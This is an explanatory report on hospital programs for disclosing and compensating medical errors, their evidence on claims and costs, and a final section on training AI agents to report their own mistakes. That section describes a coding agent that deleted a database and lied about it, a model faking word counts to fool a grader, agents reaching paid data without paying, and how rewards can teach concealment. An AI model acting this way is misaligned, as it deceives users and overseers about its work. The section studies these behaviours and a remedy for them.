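Hickson and colleagues argue that the program succeeded despite its flawed start. The injury was short-lived and the mistake indefensible, so a hospital concerned mainly with liability would probably have paid a modest sum and learned nothing about the surgeon. Hickson and colleagues invented the case to make this point, so it shows how a CRP could work but gives no evidence of how often one does. It also shows how easily investigators can accept a convenient answer. The leaders discovered the truth only because the surgeon had told the patient a different story and the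 patient repeated it.

### Why the model suited Michigan

Michigan had several advantages that many hospitals lack. It employed its doctors, so one organization could speak for everyone involved in the patient's care. It had also insured itself since 1985, so it could decide to pay without persuading an outside insurer. Any money the program saved stayed within the health system.

Michigan also settled in the institution's name. Such settlements rarely put an individual doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank, which other hospitals and licensing boards can consult, so doctors at Michigan had less to lose by admitting a mistake. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues report that many clinicians elsewhere still worry about how a CRP could affect their Data Bank records, liability and insurance premiums.

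Many American hospitals have an open medical staff, in which independent doctors treat patients but buy their own insurance. If the physician in the insulin case were independent and the nurse were an employee, two insurers might have to agree on who was at fault and how much each should pay. The physician's insurer could refuse, and the hospital could hardly explain the overdose to the patient without implicating the physician. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe how MedStar Health, a large community system, introduced a CRP. They report that hospitals, including those with open medical staffs, have had particular trouble with the resolution stage.

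Boothman and colleagues accept that each hospital must adapt the model, but they believe any hospital that adopts its main elements should get similar results. They suggest a hospital can begin by using its existing defense lawyers differently, at no extra cost. They also say the program would have collapsed without the support of senior physicians, who helped overcome objections from the university's legal circles. The change therefore depended on more than money and insurance arrangements.

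### How closely other hospitals followed the procedure

In 2010, AHRQ began funding seven demonstration projects at a total cost of $19.7 million. These gave the best opportunity to test the model elsewhere, since several of them introduced or extended programs for disclosure and compensation. James Bell Associates and the RAND Corporation independently evaluated all seven.

Five large teaching hospitals in New York City recorded 125 CRP cases. Staff documented an initial disclosure to the patient or family in 79 percent of cases, an explanation of why the harm occurred in 88 percent, and an expression of sympathy that did not accept responsibility in 64 percent. It seems odd that explanations were more common than initial disclosures, since explaining a harm also discloses it. Perhaps staff sometimes forgot to record the first conversation, or waited until the investigation was over to tell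 patients.

The New York hospitals had more trouble offering compensation and apologies that accepted responsibility. Of the 125 cases, 20 led to a claim or lawsuit within 12 to 15 months of completing the program. Eleven of those 20 involved substandard care that caused harm, and the hospital had offered compensation in only 3 of the 11.

Those 11 cases are a biased sample of the cases that deserved an offer. Patients who received a good offer had less reason to make a claim, so cases in which the hospital offered nothing were more likely to end up among the 20. The true rate of offers may well have been higher than 3 in 11. But even a few failures to make an offer are serious, because the first Michigan principle promises these patients quick and fair compensation.

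The results in Massachusetts look better. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism*, studied 989 events at two academic medical centers and two of their community hospitals, and concluded that the hospitals followed the procedure well. Ninety-one percent of the events did not qualify for compensation, so the hospital's main task was usually to explain what had happened.

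The 9 percent that did qualify is close to Gallagher's estimate that 8 to 10 percent of harm events result from an error or system failure. It is far lower than the 58 percent of adverse events that Leape and colleagues attributed to errors, possibly because they studied disabling injuries, while a CRP that searches widely for harm will pick up many minor events and known complications. Hospitals may also judge their own care too kindly. An outside panel would have to review the same events to find out. Program staff recorded the adherence data too, so the figures could miss conversations that patients felt went badly.

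The University of Illinois Medical Center at Chicago started a CRP called Seven Pillars four years before it received a federal grant. Under the program, incident reports rose by 52 percent and consultations with patients by 91 percent, according to AHRQ. The grant also paid for ten other hospitals to copy the program. They adopted the training and materials, but without new staff or time set aside for the work, they struggled to carry out parts of the program and to supply data on claims. The evaluators gave the ten sites a rating of "no evidence", so it is unclear whether the program helped patients there or was mostly not put into practice.

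A project in Washington State had a similar outcome. It trained almost 400 coaches to help clinicians with disclosure, but no one could judge the effect because too few cases went through its CRP and participating organizations tracked them too differently. In a survey, a third of the coaches were enthusiastic about the training but doubted that their leaders shared a clear vision of how to use it.

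These projects had federal funding and researchers to collect data, which most hospitals do not. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues write that most health care organizations have no CRP and that those with one may apply it inconsistently. They know of no organization that measures its program comprehensively. Between 2018 and 2020, experts developed a set of standard measures with money donated by families of people who had died from medical errors. Few hospitals have kept collecting these measures. Hospitals' software for tracking harm is poorly suited to CRPs, so most hospitals that measure their programs use separate spreadsheets. Some hospitals also fear that plaintiffs' lawyers would obtain the figures.

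### What patients in the programs said

The most detailed evidence from patients comes from the interviews in *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury* (Moore, Bismark and Mello, 2017), in which families said they wanted doctors to stop talking and listen. Eighteen of the 30 patients and relatives described their experience of the program as positive overall and continued to use the hospital. Patients and relatives were most satisfied when staff were empathetic and avoided confrontation, including when discussing money.

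Opinions of the compensation were more divided. Sixteen of the 30 considered it adequate, but 17 said the hospital had not been proactive enough in offering it, even though the central promise of a CRP is to make an offer without waiting for a demand.

Patients also wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a repeat, but 24 of the 30 said they had heard nothing about it. Some of the hospitals may have made improvements without mentioning them. Almost everyone in Mazor's survey of health plan members wanted this information after an error, and sharing it would have taken the hospitals very little effort.

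The study interviewed thirty people from three hospitals, who cannot represent everyone who goes through a CRP, and it had no comparison group of patients from hospitals without one. The interviews are better evidence of where the programs disappoint people than of how often they do. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, who support CRPs, also accept that the programs may not always meet patients' needs, and warn that poorer patients are at particular risk of bad experiences after harm.

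### The case against CRPs

Critics argue that CRPs serve hospitals better than they serve patients. The law professor Gabriel Teninbaum made an early version of this argument in *How Medical Apology Programs Harm Patients* (2011). The hospital decides whether its own care was reasonable, proposes the payment and saves money if the patient accepts too little. It has lawyers and experts, while the patient may be ill, grateful for the apology and unaware of what a similar injury would be worth in court. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of research on hospitals' responses to harm, concludes that hospitals seem to adopt CRPs both to meet patients' needs and to avoid lawsuits.

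Defenders reply that lawyers are welcome. Michigan explained its approach to local plaintiffs' lawyers and judges at the outset, and Boothman and colleagues say lawyers began contacting the health system to discuss cases before filing claims. In the sponge case, the leaders assure the patient that hiring a lawyer will not change how they treat him. Moore and colleagues interviewed 40 patients, relatives and staff, and 35 thought it helped to include patients' lawyers in the discussions. But permission to bring a lawyer does little for patients who do not realize they need one. A hospital could answer this criticism more fully by paying for independent legal advice before the patient signs a settlement.

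It is hard to tell whether CRPs underpay patients. A settlement below the likely court award may still leave a patient better off, because it comes sooner and avoids the cost and uncertainty of a trial. Most patients injured by negligence never make a claim, so even a modest offer could be more than they would otherwise get, though it could be a bad bargain for a patient who would have sued and won. As with payments under apology laws, the question could be settled only by comparing what patients received with what they actually lost, and hospitals rarely publish the details.

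Critics also object that hospitals do not tell patients the program exists. Patients who have never heard of it cannot ask for an investigation or notice when the hospital skips a step. Michigan publicizes its program, but this only partly solves the problem because an injured patient is unlikely to have read about it. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues report that patient advocates think it is dangerous to leave hospitals accountable only to themselves for using a CRP, and that skeptics of regulators want hospitals to publish data on their programs.

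The third objection is that settlements in the institution's name shield doctors. If a surgeon harms several patients and the hospital pays in its own name each time, the database may have no record of the surgeon when another hospital considers hiring him. Defenders can answer that individual reports make doctors less willing to admit mistakes. Benjamin and Gallagher add that most harm arises when teams encounter system failures, so recording a payment against one person can be misleading. In the insulin case, the physician, both nurses and the hospital's tolerance of handwritten orders all contributed.

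That answer is persuasive for the insulin overdose but less so for the surgeon who refused to let nurses count sponges. His hospital had evidence about him from three earlier cases and did nothing until a patient forced it to investigate. A CRP can replace outside reporting only if the hospital is prepared to act against its own staff, including those who bring in a lot of money.

### The federal measure

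Until recently, American hospitals had little outside pressure to adopt a CRP. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has introduced the Patient Safety Structural Measure. Each year, hospitals must answer yes or no to 25 statements about their safety practices, grouped into five domains. In the domain on accountability and transparency, one statement is that the hospital has an evidence-based CRP and uses it after harm events. Another is that the hospital tracks the program's performance and reports the results to its governing board at least quarterly.

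A hospital does not have to use the federal CANDOR toolkit to answer yes. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026), its program must include:

- identification of harm events
- open and continuing communication with patients and families
- investigation, prevention and learning
- support for the clinicians involved
- financial and nonfinancial reconciliation
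- continuing support for patients and families, and a role for them in the process

The list includes compensation, which many hospitals have found hardest to provide. But CMS does not define a "harm event" for this purpose and encourages hospitals to consult their own definitions. Narrow definitions had already led hospitals to overlook harm in the inspector general's review. Hospitals also choose the measures they use to track their programs, so two hospitals could both answer yes while running very different programs.

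The first answers, covering 2025, were due by May 18, 2026. CDC collects the answers, and its *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026) allows a hospital to answer yes if it carried out a practice at any time during the year. A hospital earns one point for each domain in which it answers yes to all five statements, for a maximum of five points. A hospital with an excellent CRP could therefore still score zero for accountability if, for example, it did not work with a federally listed patient safety organization.

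Hospitals lose money for failing to answer, but not for answering no. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the payment rule issued on July 31, states that hospitals that do not meet the reporting requirements lose a quarter of their annual increase in Medicare payment rates. The summary does not list this measure among those being removed or changed.

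CMS planned to publish the first scores on its Care Compare website in the fall of 2026, and the Missouri Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Structural Measures* gave the month as October. Only the total is public. A patient who sees a score of five can infer that the hospital claims to have a CRP. A score of four could mean that the hospital lacks one, or that it has one and fell short on something unrelated, such as staff training.

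Patients For Patient Safety US's *Guardians PSSM*, a project run by patient advocates, warns that public scores will pressure hospitals to "check the box" without adopting the practices. The advocates collect patients' stories to persuade hospital leaders to take the measure seriously. New York's experience supports their concern, because all five hospitals there could have truthfully said they had a CRP even when a patient injured by substandard care received no offer. To detect such failures, CMS would have to ask how many patients were entitled to an explanation or an offer and how many received one.

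## Claims and costs after hospitals began to disclose

In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) modeled how routine disclosure would affect litigation, before hospitals had published much evidence on liability. They concluded that forecasts of fewer or cheaper lawsuits did not "withstand close scrutiny". They thought it was more pressing to ask how much litigation would grow than whether it would.

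Disclosure could dissuade some patients from claiming and prompt others to claim by revealing errors they had not suspected. The forecast depends on whether the first group would be at least as large as the second. In 2007 there was almost no direct evidence on the size of either group, so the model relied on estimates. The model also covered disclosure in general, not communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs), whose investigations and offers of compensation could change patients' decisions.

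### The Michigan results

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims that reached risk managers at the University of Michigan Health System between July 1995 and September 2007. Of these, 633 came before the disclosure program began in July 2001 and 498 came after. The main comparison excluded the changeover period and counted the program as fully in place from February 2003.

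The count included claims that began when the hospital told a patient about an error. It left out 145 claims about care at other facilities and 33 small claims by patients without lawyers. The table shows monthly averages. An encounter is a hospital discharge or an outpatient visit.

| | Before | After | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims, per 100,000 encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
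| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Claims without a lawsuit | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 | 0.52 to 1.14 |
| Total liability costs, per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.66 |
| Compensation to patients | $16.64 | $6.90 | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.67 |
| Legal costs | $2.26 | $0.88 | 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.67 |

A rate ratio is the rate after the change divided by the rate before it. For all claims, 4.52 divided by 7.03 is 0.64, so the rate fell by 36 percent. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and a ratio above 1 an increase.

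The confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. Claims vary from month to month by chance, so the measured ratio may differ from the true one. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true ratio. The interval for lawsuits, 0.22 to 0.58, is well below 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall. The interval for all claims only just excludes 1.

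The fall in claims without a lawsuit was not statistically significant, since the confidence interval runs from a drop of almost half to a rise of 14 percent. Kachalia and colleagues describe this as no change, although the best estimate was a fall of 23 percent. There is firmer evidence that fewer disputes ended up in court.

The median time from a claim's arrival to its resolution also fell, from 1.36 years to 0.95. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from $405,921 to $228,308, while the average cost of other claims did not change significantly.

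The cost figures are shares of operating revenue, so a ratio of 0.41 does not mean that the health system spent 59 percent fewer dollars. If revenue grew, the ratio would fall even if spending stayed the same. Thirty-six claims were still open when the researchers did their analysis, and all but one of them dated from after the program began. The researchers could count only what those claims had cost by March 2008, so the cost figures for the period after the program began are probably somewhat too low. The open claims are less of a problem for the drop in lawsuits, because even if every one had become a lawsuit, the yearly number would have fallen from 38.8 to 22.6.

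### Whether the program caused the fall

A before-and-after study, such as the Michigan study, compares a hospital's rate after a program began with its earlier rate. To measure the program's effect, researchers need to compare the later rate with the rate the hospital would have had without the program. The two comparisons give the same result only if nothing else would have changed the rate.

Kachalia and colleagues could not separate the program's effect from other changes in Michigan because they had no comparison hospital in the same state. Claims against doctors fell from 2000 to 2007, according to insurers' reports to the state. In 1994, Michigan had also capped compensation for pain and suffering, required a notice period before lawsuits, and tightened the rules on expert witnesses.

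There is some evidence that the program contributed to the decline in claims. The health system's claims rate was steady from 1995 until mid-2001, then fell by about 0.06 claims per 100,000 encounters each month. A law passed in 1994 is unlikely to have caused a decline that began seven years later. But claims statewide also began to fall at about the time the program started, so the timing does not rule out a common cause for both declines.

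The health system's actuaries had forecast that the claims rate would stay level through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25 percent lower, and total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent below the forecast. This is a rough estimate of *C*, and it suggests a smaller saving than the simple comparison with the past. But the forecast was probably too high, because the actuaries assumed level claims in a period when claims were falling across the state. Claims and costs might well have been below the forecast without any program.

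The records also did not show which claims began with a disclosure, because the health system had chosen not to record whether the patient or the hospital started a claim. The researchers could not reliably work out how many lawsuits had resulted from disclosure either. Claims without a lawsuit could include both demands from angry patients and the hospital's own offers to patients who had suspected nothing. If demands had fallen sharply while offers rose, neither change would have been visible in the total. Without this information, the study also cannot check the central assumption of the 2007 forecast, which concerned patients who claim only because someone told them of an error.

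Besides disclosing errors, Michigan stopped settling claims that it considered groundless and tied its investigations to work on patient safety. If lawyers learned that weak cases no longer brought a payment, they might have filed fewer of them even without the disclosures. Boothman, who designed the program, co-wrote the study. That does not invalidate the figures, but outside researchers have not been able to check them because the authors did not make the data available.

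### Lexington, Illinois and Tennessee

The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had reported encouraging results a decade before Michigan did. Its policy combined early review of injuries, disclosure, fair compensation and a continuing relationship with the patient, according to MDedge's *Disclosing medical errors*. Kachalia and colleagues write that nine years after the program began, the hospital had moved from the top quarter of its peer group for total malpractice payments to the bottom quarter.

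Comparing Lexington with its peer group is more informative than comparing it with its own history, but a change in rank does not show that disclosure caused the change. Lexington adopted its approach after losing two major malpractice cases. Costs are likely to fall after unusually expensive years whatever a hospital does, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). Veterans' hospitals also operate under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which governs claims against the federal government, so private hospitals could not assume that they would get the same results.

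A second academic example is the Seven Pillars program at the University of Illinois Medical Center at Chicago. AHRQ reports that claims fell by about 42 percent, lawsuits by 47 percent and the cost per claim by 51 percent. The average time to close a claim fell from 4 years to 2.4 years. If the reductions in claims and in cost per claim applied to the same cases, total costs would have fallen by about 72 percent, since 0.58 × 0.49 is 0.28. The hospital's self-insurance fund went from a $30 million deficit to a $40 million surplus.

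The Illinois researchers followed one health system from 2002 to 2014 and compared trends as well as averages, which protects against mistaking a decline that had already begun for an effect of the program. The federal evaluators considered the design relatively strong, but it had no comparison hospital, so another change in Illinois at the same time as the program could have caused the results. The study also does not show that other hospitals would do as well, and the ten that copied Seven Pillars supplied too little data to judge the effect on their claims.

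Physicians at Erlanger Health System in Chattanooga, Tennessee, are not hospital employees and buy their own insurance, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds* explains. Michigan, Lexington and Illinois, by contrast, did not have to persuade separate insurers for each doctor. Erlanger began its program in January 2009, and the anesthesiologist Florence LeCraw led a study of its data from 2004 to 2015. After the program began, claims fell by 66 percent, defense costs by 51 percent and the time to close a case by 53 percent, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

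These reductions suggest that a CRP does not need a single employer and insurer to operate, but they too come from comparing one health system before and after a change. The starting period, 2004 to 2008, is also short, so a few bad years in it could make the later figures look much better, particularly for defense costs, which a handful of large cases can dominate.

Smith and colleagues described the program at MedStar Health, a large community system. The federal evidence review published in 2025 did not use a MedStar study to judge how CRPs affect claims and costs, so MedStar's experience is more useful as a guide to implementing a program than as evidence of what a program saves.

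### The Massachusetts comparison

The best-known attempt to establish causation came from Massachusetts. In *Effects of a communication-and-resolution program on hospitals' malpractice claims and costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a communication-and-resolution program (CRP) with similar hospitals that did not. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, they measured claims from 2006, about six years before the program began, and from 2013 to 2017.

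In principle, a comparison group supplies the missing *C*. If claims fall at every hospital in the state, they will fall at the comparison hospitals too, and only an additional fall at the CRP hospitals will count as an effect of the program. The researchers reported that new claims declined at one of the two academic medical centers and at the community hospitals but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals. Defense costs declined at both academic centers. The program did not significantly change trends in other outcomes, and no hospital's trends worsened.

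*Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) then challenged this analysis by recalculating the results from the published tables, mainly for one of the academic centers. LeCraw had led the Tennessee study, and all three researchers support CRPs and say that a case for them exists elsewhere.

The first objection is that the comparison hospitals were not similar enough to the academic center. Before the program, compensation costs were already falling at the center but were roughly flat at the comparison hospitals, and the difference between the trends was statistically significant. The comparison hospitals therefore could not show how the center's costs would have changed without the program.

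LeCraw and colleagues also found a statistical mistake. The original researchers tested the CRP hospitals and the comparison hospitals separately, and credited the program when a trend improved significantly only at the CRP hospitals. But a change can fall just short of significance and still be real, so they should have tested whether the two groups changed by different amounts.

On the scale of the statistical model, the trend in defense costs improved by 0.131 at the academic center, which was significant, and by 0.058 at the comparison hospitals, which was not quite significant. The difference is 0.073, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from an improvement of about 0.20 to a worsening of about 0.05, so chance could easily explain it. LeCraw and colleagues compared the changes in trend this way for six measures of claims and costs and found no significant difference on any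 of them.

Their last objection is more worrying for hospitals. Claims and costs at the academic center jumped as soon as the program began, but the original study mostly examined the trends afterward. Relative to the comparison hospitals, estimated compensation costs tripled immediately and stayed at least twice as high as expected for the next four and a half years.

That estimate is shaky. LeCraw and colleagues did not have the underlying data, so they made informed guesses about the estimate's margin of error. The estimate also relies on the comparison hospitals they had just judged unsuitable. If those hospitals are unsuitable for testing whether the program saved money, they are also unsuitable for testing whether it tripled compensation.

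If the jump was real, it may not be a sign of failure. A hospital that starts to look for harm and make offers should pay some patients who would previously have received nothing. It could also settle some cases earlier, as Ho and Liu argued about apology laws. But earlier settlement alone should lead to lower costs later, and the estimates never fell back to the expected level.

The original team, Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues, answered the criticisms in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, the critics welcomed the team's statement that it had not intended a causal analysis. This concession weakens both the claim of savings and the 2018 study's conclusion that hospitals can be open and offer compensation "without adverse financial consequences", because both are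 claims about what the program caused.

### The federal evidence review

AHRQ commissioned a review of this research for a series on patient safety. In *Making healthcare safer IV*, Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published from 2010 to 2024 and found eight, covering five CRPs. The New York State Dental Association republished AHRQ's summary of the findings in *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices* (2025).

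The reviewers grouped the programs by how well hospitals had designed and implemented them, and placed the Michigan, Seven Pillars and Massachusetts programs in the most robust group. Four studies linked these programs to fewer malpractice claims, and three linked them to lower legal defense costs. The reviewers rated the strength of this evidence as low, meaning that better studies could change the conclusion. Results for other costs and outcomes conflicted or were too sparse to judge.

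They put the Tennessee program in the least robust group, for which they considered the evidence on claims and defense costs insufficient. Tennessee reported the largest fall in claims of any program described here, so the size of a reduction is a poor guide to how much confidence it deserves.

None of the eight studies, including the 2017 Massachusetts study, measured whether CRPs made patients safer. A Stanford article about the Massachusetts study, Duff-Brown's *In patient injury cases* (2017), had reported that discussing errors "leads to better patient safety". But at a 2018 briefing on the Massachusetts results and related research, Gallagher called the link to safety "largely theoretical", according to Fierce Healthcare.

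A panel of experts nevertheless voted unanimously to encourage or strongly encourage the most robust programs. All but one member thought there was too little evidence to rate the other programs. AHRQ had asked the panel to consider the importance of the problem, the reasons for the practice, possible harms and their own experience, as well as claims and costs. A member could therefore reasonably vote for a CRP on ethical grounds while doubting that it saves money.

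Kachalia and Gallagher helped write the review, and Kachalia had led both the Michigan study and the 2018 Massachusetts study. Their involvement makes the low rating more persuasive, since they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence. But AHRQ's summary does not mention the dispute over the Massachusetts results, which might have justified an even lower rating.

Another review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* (2024), defines CRPs broadly enough to include apology laws, which do not require a hospital to investigate or offer anything. Under CRPs, it lists four studies that measured the number of claims, and three of them reported a reduction. That total looks more favorable, but it combines two policies that may have quite different effects.

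### Not raising costs and lowering them

Supporters of CRPs claim that a hospital can disclose errors and offer compensation without raising its liability costs. They also make the stronger claim that doing so will save money. Kachalia and colleagues drew only the weaker conclusion in the Michigan study, although their figures showed a large fall in liability costs.

The modest claim needs less evidence, but it still depends on what would have happened without the program. If Michigan's former cost rate is set at 100, the later rate is 41. If the rate would have stayed at 100 without the program, the program cut costs by 59 percent. If it would have fallen to 50, the program cut them by 18 percent. If it would have fallen to 35, the program raised costs by 17 percent, even though the hospital spent less than before. The last case would require a remarkable fall for other reasons, which the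 actuaries' forecast does not support, so the modest claim is quite likely true of Michigan.

The main weakness of the Massachusetts results is imprecision. A study that finds no significant increase may have too few claims to detect one. The results could be consistent with a small saving, no effect or a moderate increase at an individual hospital. The finding that no hospital got significantly worse is useful reassurance against a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee that the next hospital will break even.

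These results suggest that hospitals that run a full program well are unlikely to see a large surge in claims. Programs in Michigan, Illinois and Tennessee all reported fewer claims, partly in different years, and a trend in one state cannot explain all three declines. The evidence for savings is weaker, because hospitals with disappointing results have less reason to publish them and none of the studies that found large reductions had a comparison group.

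This does not refute the 2007 forecast. *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* considered a move toward routine disclosure, and no study has shown that these hospitals told every patient harmed by an error. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that the fall in paid claims might raise doubts about whether Michigan disclosed every case. A hospital that told only patients who already suspected an error would calm them by being open, and would avoid most of the new claims that routine disclosure could prompt. The forecast could also be right about hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation, which the Michigan study did not examine.

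Which of the two claims a hospital accepts affects how it treats its program. A hospital that accepts a duty to tell patients about errors needs to know only that it can afford to. One that adopts a CRP to save money has a reason to drop it after an expensive year, or to keep the apologies and cut back on compensation offers. Kachalia made the more modest claim at the 2018 briefing, saying that hospitals "really can do the right thing without increasing their liability exposure".

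### Whether lower payments are good news

Most of Michigan's savings came from paying patients less. Total liability costs fell by $11.13 per $1,000 of revenue, and compensation accounted for $9.74 of that. Legal costs fell by a similar proportion but had been much smaller to begin with. Compensation made up 88 percent of the health system's liability spending before the program and 89 percent afterward.

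The health system also paid fewer claims, down from 53.2 a year before the program to 31.7 a year afterward. The share of closed claims that led to a payment fell from 50.5 percent to 42.8 percent. One might expect a program that promises to compensate patients quickly and fairly to pay more people, particularly since so few victims of negligence made claims under the old system.

Kachalia and colleagues suggest several harmless explanations for the fall in claims. Safety work may have prevented injuries. Some patients may have wanted an explanation and an apology, which they could now get without a claim. Others may have believed the hospital that no error had occurred. The hospital had also stopped paying to get rid of weak claims. This last explanation is plausible because Studdert and colleagues' earlier review of closed claims found that insurers and courts had paid some claims in which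 reviewers saw no error.

The hospital's figures would look the same if it had persuaded injured patients to accept too little. LeCraw, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, says that in Tennessee 43 percent of the cases in which staff explained a medical error to the patient and family ended with an apology alone, even though 60 percent of those patients had lawyers. Patients with lawyers are less likely to have given up money through ignorance. But the 43 percent may include both cases where the error caused no lasting harm and cases where it left the patient with bills.

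Lower legal costs are easier to welcome, since money spent on a long dispute doesn't compensate patients. UW Medicine, whose Center for Harm Response advises hospitals on CRPs, says that a greater share of each settlement goes to patients instead of attorneys under these programs. Michigan's accounts cannot confirm this, because they show what the health system paid but not how much of it went to patients' lawyers. However, Kachalia and colleagues report that when the health system admitted an error, many plaintiffs' lawyers began charging by the hour instead of taking a percentage of the payment. A patient could then receive a smaller settlement but keep a larger share of it.

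Suppose a court would have awarded a patient $100,000 and her lawyer would have taken a third, leaving her about $67,000, perhaps after years of waiting. If the hospital offers $80,000 within months and she pays a lawyer $5,000 to check the offer, she keeps $75,000 and the hospital saves $20,000 plus its defense costs. If it offers $40,000 and she accepts without advice, the hospital saves more, but she gets $27,000 less than she would have kept from the court award. Both of these hypothetical settlements would count as a success in a study that measured only liability costs.

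Researchers could tell them apart by having independent reviewers judge which patients deserved compensation, then comparing what those patients lost with what they kept after legal fees. In 2018, Gallagher and colleagues listed the fairness of compensation among five open questions about CRPs. Seven years later, the federal reviewers found that research still focused on hospitals' liability and costs rather than patient outcomes.

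## How AI agents are trained to report their own mistakes

A hospital can encourage or require its staff to disclose errors, and a company that builds AI agents can also shape their behavior directly through what it rewards in training. Without such training, an agent may hide a serious mistake even from a user who asks about it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a press report that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database and then lied when the user questioned it.

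### Mistakes that affect the user

A mistake affects the user when the agent either fails to do what the user asked or does it in a way the user did not allow, and the user needs to know about it to judge the result or decide what to do next.

| Mistake | Example | What the user could do if told |
|---|---|---|
| A failed task reported as done | A backup fails, but the agent reports that the data is safe | Run the backup another way |
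| A deleted file | The agent deletes the wrong folder and rebuilds most of it from an older copy | Try to recover the missing changes |
| A wrong figure already sent on | The agent emails a client a price with a misplaced decimal point | Correct the price before the client accepts it |
| A restriction worked around | The agent gets data from a paid service without paying | Pay for the data or stop using it |

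The last example resembles cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which the company's Claude models reached data that required an access token or a fee. If the agent does everything else the user wanted, the user has no reason to ask how it got the data. An agent that starts to delete the wrong folder but stops in time has had a near miss, and the user loses little by not hearing about it.

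An agent reports a mistake when it tells someone that something did go wrong, as in "The price I sent your client this morning was ten times too high." This differs from stating uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure this price is right," which warns that something may be wrong. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes does neither, because it applies equally to every answer.

An agent may also apologize only because a user demands it. If a user insists that a correct price is wrong and the agent apologizes and changes it, the agent has admitted a mistake it did not make and introduced a real one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that models can become overly agreeable when training puts too much weight on what users prefer. Training that rewarded any admission, true or false, could make this worse, so developers also need to reward an agent for standing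 by correct work.

### How reward can teach silence

Training can reward an agent for hiding that it mistakenly deleted a folder, even if nobody at the company wants it to deceive anyone. This happens when the grader, often another AI model, sees only the agent's final report and scores a claim of success above an admission of failure.

A simple calculation shows how good the grader would have to be to prevent this. Suppose it gives 1 point for a claim of success that it believes, 0.3 points for an admitted failure, and nothing for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share *q* of false claims, an agent that has failed and claims success earns on average:

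1 − *q*

This is more than 0.3 whenever *q* is below 0.7, so with these invented scores, the grader would have to catch at least 70 percent of false claims for honesty to score as well as concealment.

The developer could instead give 0.9 points for an admitted failure, and the grader would then need to catch only 10 percent of false claims. But an agent that can earn that much by admitting failure has little reason to work hard at a difficult task. When a single score rewards both good work and honesty about bad work, raising the reward for one can weaken the incentive for the other.

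### OpenAI's confession training

OpenAI published a method in December 2025 that gives honesty a score of its own. It trains a model to produce a confession, a separate report on whether its main answer followed its instructions. OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in four steps:

1. The model answers the user. Training judges this main answer in the usual way, on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
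2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, analyzes whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is, and how well it covers the uncertainties.
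4. That score affects only the training of the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the main answer.

The agent that deleted the folder could therefore claim success in its main answer, earn the full reward, and then earn a further reward for confessing to the deletion. In a follow-up post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets wrongdoers turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. They hypothesize that such training will make confessions as honest as possible.

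The researchers ran confession training alongside ordinary training. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they used it about a quarter of the time, on different examples from those used to train the model to do tasks well.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader that it had followed the pattern. In OpenAI's published English text, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. When the system message asked for a confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

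### How well confessions worked

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. Each test had one of four outcomes:

| | Model confesses to a violation | Model does not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model broke its instructions | True positive | False negative |
| Model followed its instructions | False positive | True negative |

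The average probability of a false negative, which OpenAI defines as the model both breaking its instructions and failing to confess, was 4.4 percent across the tests. The share of violations that go unconfessed also depends on how often the model breaks its instructions. In 1,000 tests, a rate of 4.4 percent would mean 44 unconfessed violations. That would be 22 percent of all violations if the model broke its instructions in 200 tests, but 5.5 percent if it broke them in 800.

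OpenAI tested whether a grader that can be fooled about the main answer can also be fooled about the confession, using a weak model to score both. During training, the weak grader gave the main answers higher scores, but they became less accurate according to a stronger grader. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100 percent of the cases in which it had broken its instructions.

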